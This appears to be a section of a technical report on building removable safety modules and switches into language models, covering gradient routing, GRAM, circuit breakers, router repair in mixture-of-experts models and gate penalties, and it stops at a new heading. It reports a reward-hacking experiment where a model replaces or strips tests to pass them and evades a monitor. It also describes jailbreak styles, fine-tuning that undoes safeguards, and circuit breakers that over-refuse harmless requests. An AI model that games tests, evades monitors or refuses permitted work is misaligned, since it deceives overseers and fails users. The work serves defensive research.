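The Safe Transformer's bit and the password locks changed a model's answers but left its knowledge in place. Gradient routing is an attempt to store the knowledge itself in a module that the developer can later remove. During training, the developer decides which parameters each piece of text can change, so that hazardous text mostly changes that module.

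### Blocking part of the gradient

Cloud and colleagues introduced gradient routing in 2024 by adding one multiplier to backpropagation. The slope at a point v in the network becomes

slope at v = Σ α(v,u) · (slope at u) · ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over the points u that v feeds into. Setting every α to 1 gives ordinary backpropagation, and setting one of them to 0 blocks the signal along that connection. The developer chooses these values separately for each training example, and the forward pass stays the same.

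In code, this takes a stop-gradient, an operation that leaves a value unchanged in the forward pass and sends back a gradient of zero:

```
output = layer(x)
x = mask * output + (1 - mask) * stop_gradient(output)
```

The two terms always add up to `output`, so the mask doesn't change the model's predictions. Gradients flow back only through the entries where the mask is 1.

In the toy network, suppose the gate is fully open, so u = x + b, and both x and b start at (0, 0). The second score again stands for the next word of a text about growing a pathogen. One ordinary step of size 1 on that text moves both x and b to (−0.5, 0.5), and the probability of the hazardous word rises from 0.5 to 0.88. Closing the gate lowers it only to 0.73, because the step changed x too. If a mask blocks the gradient to x, only b moves, and the probability is 0.73 with the gate open and 0.5 with it closed. Closing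 the gate therefore removes the step's entire effect.

### Expand, Route, Ablate

Cloud and colleagues turned this into a three-step recipe for removing a capability from a language model:

1. Expand: add randomly initialised neurons to some layers before training.
2. Route: train on next-token prediction, but on selected tokens in the unwanted text, lower the learning rate of the original neurons in those layers, possibly below zero.
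3. Ablate: delete the added neurons, then fine-tune very briefly on other text to repair the damage.

One test of gradient masking used a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The unwanted fifth of the data was any story that mentioned a forest, tree or woodland. When some of these stories had no label, the method removed more of the model's ability to predict them than data filtering did, which trains a new model without the labelled stories. But the model also got worse at the other stories, and the damage grew with the amount of data routed to the removable module.

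A larger test used a model with 0.7 billion parameters and routed 20 tokens, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. Deleting those neurons raised the loss by about 1.7 on virology text and about 1.9 on general web text. After brief retraining on web text to repair the damage, and on two virology examples to try to restore the capability, the loss was still 0.18 higher on virology but only 0.03 higher on web text. That gap somewhat overstates how well the method works, because retraining on two examples is a weak attack.

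### Absorption

Gradient routing may have an advantage over the simpler option of leaving labelled hazardous text out of training. Labels miss some hazardous text, and a filtered model still learns from the text they miss. With gradient routing, what the model learns from this unlabelled text may also end up mostly in the chosen region, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

In one experiment, a model with 303 million parameters was trained with gradients masked on the token "California", so that they passed through only one entry of the residual stream in the middle layers. After training, the tokens most closely aligned with that entry also included "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the masking was never applied to those tokens.

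Their explanation is that routing first creates useful features in the chosen region. Those features then help predict related text, which reduces the error on it, so training does less to build the same features in the rest of the network.

The toy network shows how large this effect could be. Suppose labelled examples have moved b to (−2, 2) while x is still at (0, 0). If the gate is open for an unlabelled hazardous text, the model already gives the right word a probability of 0.982, so the gradient on x is only (0.018, −0.018). With the gate closed, it would be (0.5, −0.5), about 28 times as large.

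The module therefore has to be active on unlabelled text. This may be why DEMix, an earlier design with a separate expert for each type of data, did badly in the same test. It processed unlabelled forest stories as ordinary ones, without the forest expert, so the ordinary expert learned them in full.

### Selective gradient masking

Blocking the gradient at a neuron's output also changes the gradients of every earlier layer, since part of their signal came through that neuron. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, avoid this with selective gradient masking (SGTM). They compute all gradients as usual, then discard those of the general parameters just before the update. Their rule depends on the label:

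| Text | Forward pass | Parameters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as unwanted | Whole network | Dedicated ones only |
| Labelled as wanted | Dedicated parameters set to zero | General ones only |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | All |

The middle row trains the network to work without the dedicated part, which reduces the damage when the developer deletes it.

Shilov and colleagues trained models on English and Spanish stories and tried to confine Spanish to one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 feed-forward neurons in each layer. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted those heads and neurons, the model was about as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. This leakage, equal to 0.7% of the unlabelled tokens, fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

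They also measured which parameters would change most on unlabelled text. Spanish mainly affected the dedicated parameters and English the general ones, as absorption predicts. But the general parameters received updates of similar size from both languages, so gradient size doesn't fully explain why so little Spanish leaked.

The more realistic test removed biology knowledge from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. At any given level of general knowledge, SGTM left the model worse at biology than filtering did, even when the filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental articles. The SGTM model and the strictly filtered model both needed 350 steps of retraining to recover the biology knowledge, while a model that had learned biology and then undergone a standard unlearning method needed 50 steps.

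### How GRAM trains its modules

In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio, in collaboration with Anthropic, extended this work to several capabilities at once with gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM). GRAM adds one small feed-forward module per hazardous domain to each layer, beside the large general block. Each training batch follows one of two procedures.

For a batch of virology papers:

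1. Switch on the general block and the virology module, and leave the other modules off.
2. Predict the next tokens and compute the usual loss.
3. Always update the virology module. Update the general weights only some of the time (half of the batches in the main experiment) and freeze them otherwise.

For a batch of general text:

1. Switch on the general block. In a fifth of the batches, also switch on one module at random.
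2. Predict the next tokens and compute the usual loss.
3. Update everything that was on.

Each module has its own optimiser, which takes no step when the module is frozen. This prevents momentum and weight decay from changing the module's weights during training on data it isn't meant to learn from.

The method switches on random modules because the general block has to work in every configuration. In tests on children's stories, Roland and colleagues varied how often they switched on a random module. When they never did, general performance was 0.98 with all modules off but 0.87 with one on. When they always did, the general block came to depend on the modules, and performance with all of them off fell to 0.79. At rates in between, both figures were about 0.93.

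### What the compute ratio measures

Each figure is a compute ratio, the fraction of the baseline's training needed to reach the modified model's loss. The baseline is an ordinary model trained on all the data. If it trained for 10,000 steps and reached that loss at step 6,000, the ratio is 0.6. Roland and colleagues estimate the step from a curve fitted to the baseline's loss over time, which also allows ratios above 1.

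The loss averages over every token, and most tokens in a virology paper are ordinary words that a model can learn to predict from other text, so a ratio of 0.6 on a removed topic doesn't mean that 60% of the dangerous knowledge remains. The useful comparison is with a model that was never trained on the topic.

### Removing story topics

For the smallest test, Roland and colleagues used two million children's stories on 48 topics. Four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines, each had a module, and the other 44 made up the general data. The model had 26 million parameters. They compared GRAM with these methods:

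- Filtering trains a separate model from scratch for each combination of topics.
- LoRA trains a base model on general data only, freezes it, and then trains a small adapter for each topic. The adapter changes each weight matrix by the product of two thin matrices, so it has few parameters.
- MaxEnt starts from a model that has learned everything and trains it to spread its predictions evenly on unwanted text.
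- DEMix gives each domain an expert of equal size, with no shared general block.

The last column gives the ratio on removed topics after an attacker fine-tunes the model on 128 stories from each.

| Method | General text | Kept topics | Removed topics | Removed, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
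| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| DEMix | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

GRAM came within about 0.02 of filtering in every column and needed one training run instead of five. MaxEnt mostly hid the topics, since a short attack restored them almost completely. LoRA and DEMix were also worse at general text, which makes their low figures on removed topics less impressive.

The models' stories show the same effect. In one prompt, a boy called Samuel wakes before dawn to a strange whirring sound. In GRAM's continuation, he meets a small glowing alien when the alien module is on and sees tiny robots working in the fields when it is off.

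### Removing hazardous domains

The main experiment used 800-million-parameter models. The data comprised 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens for each of four domains: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Lisp stood in for a company's private code. The general data included ordinary scientific papers in the same format, so that a module couldn't look useful just by learning how papers are laid out.

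GRAM and LoRA came close to matching filtering on general text, kept domains and removed domains, and both resisted retraining about as well. MaxEnt again lost most of its effect under retraining. The attacker had roughly half a million tokens per domain, about 1.3% of what the models had trained on. Roland and colleagues expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more, even from a filtered model.

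GRAM did better than LoRA when several modules were on at once. Its virology performance stayed the same with all four modules on, although it had never trained in that configuration. LoRA got worse in every category when its adapters were added together. Since GRAM's four modules can be combined freely, one training run gives 16 possible models.

A module can also be partly on. Increasing the multiplier on its output from 0 to 1 smoothly improved performance on its domain and left general performance unchanged. The multiplier therefore works as a gate in the same sense as in the toy network, even though training used only the values 0 and 1.

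The separation seems to depend more on the training procedure than on the module's shape. In 100-million-parameter models, GRAM gave similar results when Roland and colleagues replaced its modules with LoRA adapters of the same size.

### When half the labels are missing

To test absorption, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of a 400-million-parameter model's training data. For the unlabelled half, GRAM switched on and updated every module, while filtering and LoRA treated the data as general text.

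| Method | General text | Removed domains |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.96 | 0.60 |
| Filtering | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| LoRA | about the same as GRAM or filtering | 0.85 |

All three did better on general text than a model trained on data filtered with perfect labels (which scored 0.92), probably because related hazardous text also teaches some general skills.

This is the strongest result in favour of gradient routing, since real labels are never complete. But half of the labels were missing at random. A real classifier tends to miss particular kinds of text, such as hazardous advice in unusual wording, and the module might never learn the features needed to absorb them.

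The explanation is also less certain than the result. Roland and colleagues attribute the result to absorption but did not test that directly. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) later ran small exploratory experiments in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They did not find gradients separating as clearly as Shilov and colleagues had, and they call their evidence for absorption weak.

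### Larger models

Roland and colleagues trained models of seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, keeping hazardous text at 1% of the general data. GRAM's results were close to those of filtering at every size. The compute ratio on removed domains fell as the models grew, and retraining recovered less.

That trend is relative to an unrestricted baseline that also improves with size. As Roland and colleagues point out in their summary of the work, bigger models are still better in absolute terms at the skills they are supposed to lack. Misuse depends on that absolute ability, so a falling ratio doesn't guarantee that a larger model is safe.

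The two largest sizes had only one run each, and GRAM's result on kept virology at 5 billion parameters was unexpectedly high. The likely cause is a change in how the code combined batches. In smaller models, each update used only one kind of data. At 5 billion parameters, each update mixed several kinds but kept every module's gradient separate. In a single comparison at 200 million parameters, that change raised the ratio on kept domains from 0.75 to 1.11 and barely affected removed ones. A module can therefore learn much less than it should because of an implementation detail unrelated to its design.

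### What training learns and what it doesn't

Because the data's label sets GRAM's switches, training only shapes the network around them.

Masking gradients avoids most of the problems in the earlier sections. The switch doesn't need to receive a gradient, so it can't saturate or move the wrong way, and the modules differ because they learn from different text. A bypass is still possible, but GRAM reduces that risk by limiting how often hazardous text can change the general weights.

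GRAM has no learned router to detect hazardous requests, so a public service that chose modules for each request would still need a separate classifier to do this.

Gradient routing can work alongside a learned gate if the gate has labels of its own. Cloud and colleagues trained a small agent to walk to diamonds and avoid ghosts on a five-by-five grid, using two experts and a gate that mixed them. When they could see which square the agent had reached, they updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to select it. Otherwise they trained everything as usual. With labels on 5% of episodes, the diamond expert did about as well as the other methods with six times as many labeled episodes.

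### Separation without blocking gradients

A related method does not change any gradients. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) give each layer 500 shared neurons and a pool of 8,000 others, called sinks. Each source of text, such as a Wikipedia article, activates the shared neurons and its own fixed, random set of 100 sinks. Two articles share only 1.25 sinks on average, so six million articles can use the same pool.

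When a fact appears in only one article, its gradient reaches both the shared neurons and that article's sinks. Text from every other article keeps changing the shared neurons, but few other articles change those sinks. According to Ghosal and colleagues, the sinks therefore learn the fact first, the error disappears, and any trace of the fact in the shared neurons fades.

In a one-billion-parameter model, switching off an article's sinks removed the facts found only in that article and preserved those that also appeared elsewhere, much like retraining without the article. After the *Harry Potter* books were removed from another model, fine-tuning on part of the books brought the rest back no faster than in a model that had never seen them. Fine-tuning reversed an ordinary unlearning method within ten steps.

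GRAM depends more on blocking gradients. When Roland and colleagues always let unwanted stories update the general weights, the ratio on removed topics was 0.89, compared with 0.69 when they never did. One possible reason is that a story topic recurs across thousands of texts, so shared neurons are trained on it often enough to learn it. Hazardous knowledge that appears in many papers would have the same problem if each paper were its own source. A developer would have to decide before training to treat the whole domain as one source.

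### Adding modules after pretraining

Nobody has yet shown how to turn a GRAM model into a chat assistant. Instruction tuning changes the general weights again, and Roland and colleagues note that it could strengthen or weaken the separation. They had not applied the method to any of Anthropic's production models.

Ward and colleagues address the narrower problem of removing bad behaviour that a model picks up after pretraining. They freeze an existing model and add two adapters, one to keep and one to delete. A monitor looks for answers that earn reward by cheating. Only the deletable adapter learns from flagged answers, and both adapters learn from the rest. They also train the adapter they keep by itself on separate tasks where cheating is impossible.

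In an arithmetic task written as code, an eight-billion-parameter model could cheat in three ways, but a monitor could detect only one, replacing the test with one that always passes. Penalising detected cheats taught the model to remove a check from the test instead, which it did on about 26% of problems. With gradient routing, the model used the detectable cheat on up to 38% of problems during training, but it hardly cheated at all after one of its two adapters was deleted. When both adapters were updated on everything, deleting one still left a cheating rate of about 22%.

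The model never adopted the undetectable cheats during the routed training, possibly because it was already earning its reward with the detectable one. So this experiment supports the method but isn't evidence of absorption. It also tested a habit learned during post-training. Deleting the module would not remove knowledge of virology that the frozen model already had.

### Does modular training cost performance?

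The main objection to all of these methods is that a network usually predicts best when every parameter can learn from all the training data. A developer in a competitive market may not accept a weaker model to get a safety switch.

GRAM's results show this trade-off. When the general weights were always frozen on unwanted stories, the ratio was 0.90 on general text and 0.88 on kept topics. Without freezing, the ratios rose to 0.97 and 1.04, but the unwanted topics became much harder to remove. As a compromise, the main story experiment froze the general weights on 70% of the batches of unwanted stories.

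The first version of gradient masking noticeably damaged the rest of the model, but later versions do less damage. Shilov and colleagues estimate that SGTM needs 5–6% more computation on Wikipedia to reach the same general performance. GRAM's 800-million-parameter model was nearly as good as the baseline on general text. Ghosal and colleagues found no measurable loss on four standard benchmarks. Their model averaged 56.0% and an ordinary one 55.5%, though one-billion-parameter models score too low on such tests to reveal much. Ward and colleagues report that their method often does worse on the intended task than penalising detected cheats, partly because some useful skills end up in the adapter they delete.

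GRAM saves a developer a lot if the alternative is training five filtered models, but it adds expense if the alternative is training a single model and relying on refusals and classifiers. The largest model tested with GRAM so far had 5 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. When all the data have labels and each customer needs only one domain, LoRA performed about as well as GRAM and is simpler to add to an existing training process.

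Some loss of useful capabilities may be unavoidable. If making vaccines and making weapons depend on the same knowledge, no choice of mask can remove one capability without affecting the other.

### Protecting a component from other losses

A stop-gradient can also do the opposite and keep a component from learning. In the toy network, writing the sum as u = x + stop_gradient(g)·b lets next-token prediction train the branch b but not the gate g. A designer could then train the gate on safety labels alone, without next-token prediction also training it to open.

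Fang (2026) reports a small study of this kind of protection in *Write-Protected Discrete Bottlenecks for Language-Grounded World Models*. A simulated agent turned what it saw into one of 64 symbols, and a scripted teacher supplied names for the objects. When the naming loss could change the symbol layer through a standard Gumbel-softmax, the layer collapsed to about two symbols in four of five runs. Naming accuracy never exceeded 9.4% in five attempts to prevent this, such as raising the temperature or lowering the learning rate.

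Blocking the gradient prevented the collapse but left the symbols without names. Fang added a table that counts how often each name occurs with each symbol, and a rule for splitting symbols that several objects share. With 36 objects, the full system named 97.2% correctly, compared with 22.2% without the splitting rule.

The protected layer was a fixed random projection that no loss ever trained, so its stability was almost guaranteed. Six toy configurations also can't establish Fang's broader claim that language gradients must never enter such a layer. For a safety gate, the protection would be only partial because, as with a frozen router, the gate's input vectors can still change and the rest of the network can still learn to bypass it.

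## Can losses on internal activity train a circuit breaker or a safe route?

Gradient masking controls which parameters a text can change, but the loss in GRAM still depends only on the model's output. An auxiliary loss can act directly on the residual stream, a router's probabilities or a gate, even when the output hardly depends on that part.

### Turning harmful activity aside

The circuit-breaker training of Zou and colleagues, which they call representation rerouting, uses two such losses. It keeps a frozen copy of the original model and trains LoRA adapters on a second copy, using one set of harmful texts and one set of harmless ones. Let h be the internal vector at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀ the vector that the frozen copy produces for the same text. The losses are

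harmful text: L₁ = max(0, cos(h, h₀))

harmless text: L₂ = ‖h − h₀‖

The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so L₁ no longer changes harmful activity once it is at a right angle to its old direction. L₂ is the distance that harmless activity has moved. Training starts with all the weight on L₁ and gradually shifts weight to L₂ until the two are equal.

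Suppose h₀ = (1, 0) for a harmful text, and training has already turned h to (0.8, 0.6). The cosine is 0.8, and its gradient at h is (0.36, −0.48). A gradient descent step on h with learning rate 1 gives (0.44, 1.08) and lowers the cosine to 0.38. A second step gives about (−0.29, 1.38), which makes the cosine negative and L₁ zero. The vector has also grown from length 1 to 1.41, because the gradient of a cosine is always perpendicular to h, so each step lengthens h. Zou and colleagues found that the length often rose dramatically in real models once the breaker took effect, although greater length lowers neither loss on harmful text.

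When training begins, h equals h₀, so the cosine is at its maximum and has zero slope. In exact arithmetic, training on L₁ could never start. In practice, rounding error or any other small random disturbance is enough to start it, because the slope grows as soon as the two vectors differ.

Since this training only changes weights and adds no separate switch, a vetted laboratory would need a different copy of the model.

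In the original 2024 tests, circuit breaking cut the average success rate of attacks on Llama-3-8B from 38.1% to 3.8%, and on a Mistral model from 76.7% to 9.8%, with almost no loss on standard benchmarks. Later results were more mixed. In *X-Boundary*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that it protected strongly against attacks spread over several turns of conversation, but also led to many more refusals of harmless requests. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it worked well in ordinary tests and complemented training-data filtering, but that fine-tuning on harmless text quickly undid it. In *From Detection to Refusal* (2026), which proposes a rival method, a circuit-breaker model did worse than the original model on a small set of adversarial prompts.

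A two-dimensional example reproduces the extra refusals. Suppose training can change activity only by a linear map, with harmful text at (1, 0) and ordinary text at (0, 1). A map that sends (1, 0) to (0, 1) and leaves (0, 1) alone brings both losses to zero. But if a harmless question that mentions a dangerous subject, such as what meth does to the body, is at (0.6, 0.8), the same map moves it to (0, 1.4), removing everything it shared with harmful text. If the developer adds this question to the harmless set and requires its activity to stay the same too, the only possible map is the one that changes nothing, so the breaker no longer acts on harmful text either.

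A real network is nonlinear and can separate the cases better than this. Still, Lu and colleagues attribute the extra refusals to the same overlap. They added a third loss that pushes activity on refusals away from activity on borderline harmless questions. The added loss removed much of the over-refusal and kept most of the protection.

### Repairing experts, then routes

In a mixture-of-experts model, an internal loss can also be applied to the router. *Routing-Aware Safety Alignment for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a shortcut in ordinary safety training. Fine-tuning every parameter on refusals can lower the loss by routing harmful prompts to experts that already refuse. The experts that used to comply then receive few of these prompts and little gradient from them, so they barely change.

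To test this, they recorded the routes that the original OLMoE model used for disguised harmful prompts, then forced the fine-tuned model to use the same routes on those prompts. The fine-tuned model's rate of harmless responses fell from 99–100% to 54–61%. That was still above the original model's 10–47%, so fine-tuning had made some experts safer, but much of the apparent safety came from the new routes.

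Their alternative, RASA, dates from February 2026 and works in rounds:

1. Pair each harmful prompt that the model refuses with a disguised version that it answers.
2. For each expert, take the share of disguised prompts that activate it and subtract the share of plain ones. An expert active on 30% of the disguised prompts and 10% of the plain ones scores 0.2. Select the highest scorers, roughly 10–15% of the experts.
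3. Freeze the router and every other expert, and train the selected experts to refuse the disguised prompts.
4. Freeze all the experts, and train the router to send disguised prompts along the routes of the plain ones.

The loss in the last step is the average over layers of

Σ qᵢ·ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

where qᵢ is the average probability that the router gives expert i on plain prompts and pᵢ is the average on disguised ones. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. A stop-gradient holds q fixed. With two experts, q = (0.9, 0.1) and p = (0.4, 0.6), the loss is 0.55. For a single prompt, the gradient for each score is pᵢ − qᵢ, here −0.5 and +0.5, and one step of size 1 cuts the loss to 0.17. This gradient reaches every expert, including those the router didn't pick, which the ordinary router gradient can't do.

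The steps alternate so that training can't lower the loss just by sending prompts to different experts. While the router is frozen, the experts that produced the bad answers have to change. Repairing them isn't enough, because an unfamiliar attack may reach an unrepaired expert, and the repairs can also shift harmless prompts towards experts that now refuse. The router step is meant to limit both problems.

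Liang and colleagues tested the method on OLMoE, Qwen3-30B-A3B and Mixtral-8x7B. The three attacks in the table scramble the characters of a request, place it inside nested stories, or rephrase it persuasively. The last column gives refusals of safe prompts from XSTest. SteerMoE suppresses suspect experts while the model runs, without any training. SafeMoE is a routing loss from 2025.

| Model and method | Harmless: scrambled | Harmless: stories | Harmless: persuasion | Safe prompts refused |
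|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, original | 47% | 10% | 24% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SteerMoE | 50% | 13% | 27% | 17% |
| OLMoE, SafeMoE | 53% | 18% | 30% | 22% |
| OLMoE, RASA | 100% | 100% | 98% | 24% |
| Qwen3, original | 4% | 4% | 9% | 5% |
| Qwen3, SteerMoE | 7% | 8% | 11% | 6% |
| Qwen3, SafeMoE | 12% | 8% | 13% | 23% |
| Qwen3, RASA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 24% |

Mixtral scored at least 97% on the mixed attacks, but these were of the same three kinds that RASA trained on. A Qwen model trained only on persuasion still gave no harmless responses to scrambled requests. OLMoE scored 20% against a system of cooperating agents that adapts its attack over several turns, and 45–55% after further training designed for conversations.

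Forcing the original routes on the RASA model left its rate of harmless responses at 94–96%, so its safety depends far less on routing. Restoring only the selected experts to their old weights cut harmless responses from 100% to 31%, whereas restoring the same number of random experts cut them only to 92%. However, training randomly chosen experts also stopped the attack used in training. It raised refusals of safe prompts by 22 to 72 percentage points, so careful selection mainly protects usefulness.

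The evidence for alternating between training the experts and the router is weaker than the evidence for repairing the experts at all. After training only the router, OLMoE gave harmless responses to about 18% of scrambled requests, compared with 47% for the original model. Training the experts and router at the same time scored only 6 to 8 points lower than alternating on the scrambled and story attacks, and on Qwen it often improved protection against attacks absent from training. Liang and colleagues attribute the lower scores to conflicting gradients, but the differences are small enough that the schedule may matter less than freezing the router in step 3.

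### Keeping a route that is already safe

SafeMoE uses nearly the same loss for a different purpose, which is to keep sending harmful prompts to their original experts during fine-tuning. In *Defending MoE LLMs against Harmful Fine-Tuning via Safety Routing Alignment*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2025) found that fine-tuning a safe model, even on harmless data, shifts harmful prompts away from those experts. The KL loss they add compares the router's probabilities on each of 100 harmful instructions with those of the model before fine-tuning.

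SafeMoE compares the same prompt in two versions of the model, while RASA compares two wordings of a request in one version. SafeMoE therefore preserves the earlier model's routes, including those that led to harmful answers on disguised prompts. This may explain its poor results in the table. RASA's loss matches only averages over a batch, so individual prompts can still take unusual routes as long as their differences cancel out in the average.

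SafeMoE does well on its own task. Fine-tuning OLMoE on 5,000 dialogue summaries and 500 harmful examples made 62% of its responses to harmful instructions unsafe, and SafeMoE reduced that to 5%. Across eight models with 7 to 141 billion parameters, unsafe responses stayed at or below 8% in all but one of the main tests, where they reached 17%. SafeMoE also alternates, switching between ordinary fine-tuning and correcting the routes, but it does so to save computation. It corrects the routes once per pass through the data, which adds about 2% to the training time. Whoever does the fine-tuning has to include this step, so SafeMoE suits a company that fine-tunes models for customers but doesn't protect against someone who has downloaded the weights and can skip it.

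### A breaker assembled after training

A developer can also build a circuit breaker without changing the model's weights, by using representations it has already learned. Zou and colleagues tested a small classifier that reads the model's internal activity and stops the answer when it detects harm. On Llama-3, the classifier cut average attack success across five tests from 32.6% to 6.8%, compared with 3.1% for rerouting. However, the attackers did not know about the classifier.

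*Tripwire* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, August 2026) goes further and uses the model's own refusal as the breaker. The method looks for neurons that respond more strongly to harmful prompts than to harmless ones and stay fairly quiet on ordinary knowledge questions. It keeps about 2,500 of them in the smaller models, or 0.24% of the candidates in Qwen2.5-7B. A logistic-regression detector, trained on 200 harmful and 200 harmless prompts, reads these neurons at the last token of a request. If it classifies the request as harmful, a clamp holds every selected neuron at its average value on harmful prompts until the answer is finished, which triggers the refusal the model learned in safety training.

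This is a switch in the strict sense, because a detector sets it and it then turns on a clamp. Only the detector needs training, and it learns from labels, as the Safe Transformer's bit does.

Zhao and colleagues also made a version with no detector. They set each selected neuron's input weights to zero and its bias to the clamped value, which makes the clamp permanent. Comparing the two versions shows what the detector contributes. MT-Bench scores the quality of ordinary answers out of 10, and refusals are counted on the same harmless prompts.

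| Model | Attack success: none / detector / permanent | MT-Bench: none / detector / permanent | Refusals: detector / permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 43.0% / 1.1% / 0.8% | 4.94 / 4.68 / 4.31 | 2.5% / 15.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.1% / 0.5% / 0.3% | 6.60 / 6.48 / 4.84 | 3.1% / 31.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.1% / 2.0% / 1.7% | 7.40 / 7.36 / 5.86 | 3.8% / 12.5% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 17.2% / 0.8% / 0.3% | 8.23 / 8.14 / 7.45 | 3.8% / 17.5% |

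The permanent clamp blocks slightly more attacks but makes the model much worse for other users. Zhao and colleagues argue that no prompt can suppress the clamped signal, but that is true only after the detector has fired, and none of the four attacks they used was designed to fool the detector. Like other refusal methods, Tripwire leaves the dangerous knowledge in the model.

### Charging for an open gate

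Tripwire's detector needs labelled prompts. A developer without labels could penalize a learned gate for being open, hoping that it will then close by default. The penalty added to the loss would be λ·g, where g is the gate's value and λ is the penalty's weight.

Suppose again that the second score in the toy network is for the next word of a text about growing a pathogen, with x = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2). The prediction loss is ln(1 + e^(1−2g)), and opening the gate lowers it at a rate of 2·sigmoid(1 − 2g). That rate is 1.46 when the gate is closed and 0.54 when it is fully open. Training settles where the rate equals the rate at which the penalty for opening the gate rises.

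| Price λ | Best gate setting | Probability of the hazardous word |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1.5 | 0 | 0.27 |

Below 0.54 the penalty achieves nothing, and above 1.46 it shuts the gate (or nearly, if the gate is a sigmoid). By contrast, a penalty of λ·g² would never shut the gate completely, however large λ is, because its slope is zero at g = 0, where opening the gate slightly still brings a benefit.

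The penalty for opening the gate is the same for every text, which makes it a poor safety signal. If the branch helps equally with cooking, a penalty of 1.5 closes the gate for recipes too. If it helps less with cooking, for example with b = (0, 1), the benefit of opening is at most 0.73, so a penalty of 1 closes the gate for recipes and leaves it half open for pathogens. The penalty closes the gate first on text where the branch is least useful, and a branch full of hazardous knowledge is most useful on hazardous text.

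Charging only on text labelled hazardous solves this, but it brings back the labels that the developer hoped to avoid.

Similar penalties were used earlier to save computation. In Graves (2016), *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, a network sets the number of steps it runs on each input, and the training loss is the task loss plus τ times a measure of the steps. If nothing limits the steps, the network tends to keep computing for as long as it can. The penalty adds the same constant, −τ, to the gradient with respect to every halting score before the last step, so any difference between easy and hard inputs has to come from the task loss.

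Graves found the behaviour quite sensitive to τ and trained 20 networks at each of many values. On one task, deciding whether up to 64 digits contained an odd number of ones, networks with a τ of 0.03 or less had an average error rate under 5%, compared with almost 40% for a network without the extra steps. *Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) applies the same penalty to the layers of an image network, where it makes computation stop earlier. *PonderNet* (2021) also criticises the sensitivity to τ, and makes halting probabilistic instead.

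Graves also reports that networks can get around a penalty in a way gate designers should expect. In a variant that penalised the average number of steps, networks gave the final step a tiny weight, which kept the penalty low, and made that step's output so large that it dominated anyway. The same can happen when a penalised gate multiplies a branch's output. If the gate shrinks tenfold while the branch's weights grow tenfold, the result is unchanged but the penalty falls to a tenth. The sparsity penalty that Louizos uses with hard-concrete gates avoids this because it penalises the probability that a gate is nonzero, rather than the gate's size.

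### Letting training set the price

Constrained training removes the need to guess λ. The developer states a limit, for example that the gate should average at most 0.1 on labelled hazardous text, and training adjusts the price after each step:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(average gate − 0.1))

where η is a small step size. The price, called a Lagrange multiplier, rises while the gate is too open and falls when there is room to spare. In the toy network it would settle at about 1.38, a value that a developer could otherwise find only by trial and error. The 2025 position paper *Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* recommends this approach over fixed penalties and lists uses in sparse image models, in fairness across 100 subgroups and in safety thresholds for language models, though none of these is a built-in safety switch.

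The limit has to apply to the right text, because a cap on the gate's average over all text would let training use the whole allowance on the passages where the branch helps most, and those could again be the hazardous ones.

A closed gate also doesn't stop the rest of the network from learning. With the gate at 0 on the pathogen text, the prediction loss still has a gradient of (0.73, −0.73) at x. One step of size 1 on x raises the probability of the hazardous word from 0.27 to 0.61, higher than it was with the gate half open, while the constraint stays satisfied. A developer who closes a gate this way also has to keep hazardous text from training the rest of the network, either by leaving it out of the prediction loss or by masking its gradient.

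## How can one tell that a trained switch works and will last?

A gate can stay within its limit while the rest of the network produces the behaviour anyway, so a developer has to test what the switch does as well as read its value. The checks below start with the easiest to run, and a switch can pass the early ones and fail a later one. There seems to be no published standard for testing safety switches, so most of these checks come from research on how trained networks compute their outputs.

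### During training

A developer can log the gate's gradient for each example at every step, before the optimiser rescales it. A batch average can mislead because it is near zero both for a gate that receives no gradient and for one that has settled. In the half-open toy gate, the gradients from hazardous text (−0.25) and refusal examples (+0.25) cancel, but their average size is still 0.25. A gate hidden by normalisation receives zero gradient from both kinds of example. The switch fails this check if, from the start of training, its gradient is no larger than rounding error on every example, even if the gate moves.

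The developer should also log the gate's effective strength, which is the size of the gated branch output g·b divided by the size of the stream x that it joins. Suppose the gate is at 0.05, the branch output has size 100 and the stream has size 10. The branch then adds a vector of size 5, half the size of the stream, although its gate looks almost shut. If a normalisation directly follows the gate, the developer has to measure the branch after the normalisation. The switch is failing if the gate value falls during training while the effective strength stays the same.

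### Does the switch respond to new inputs?

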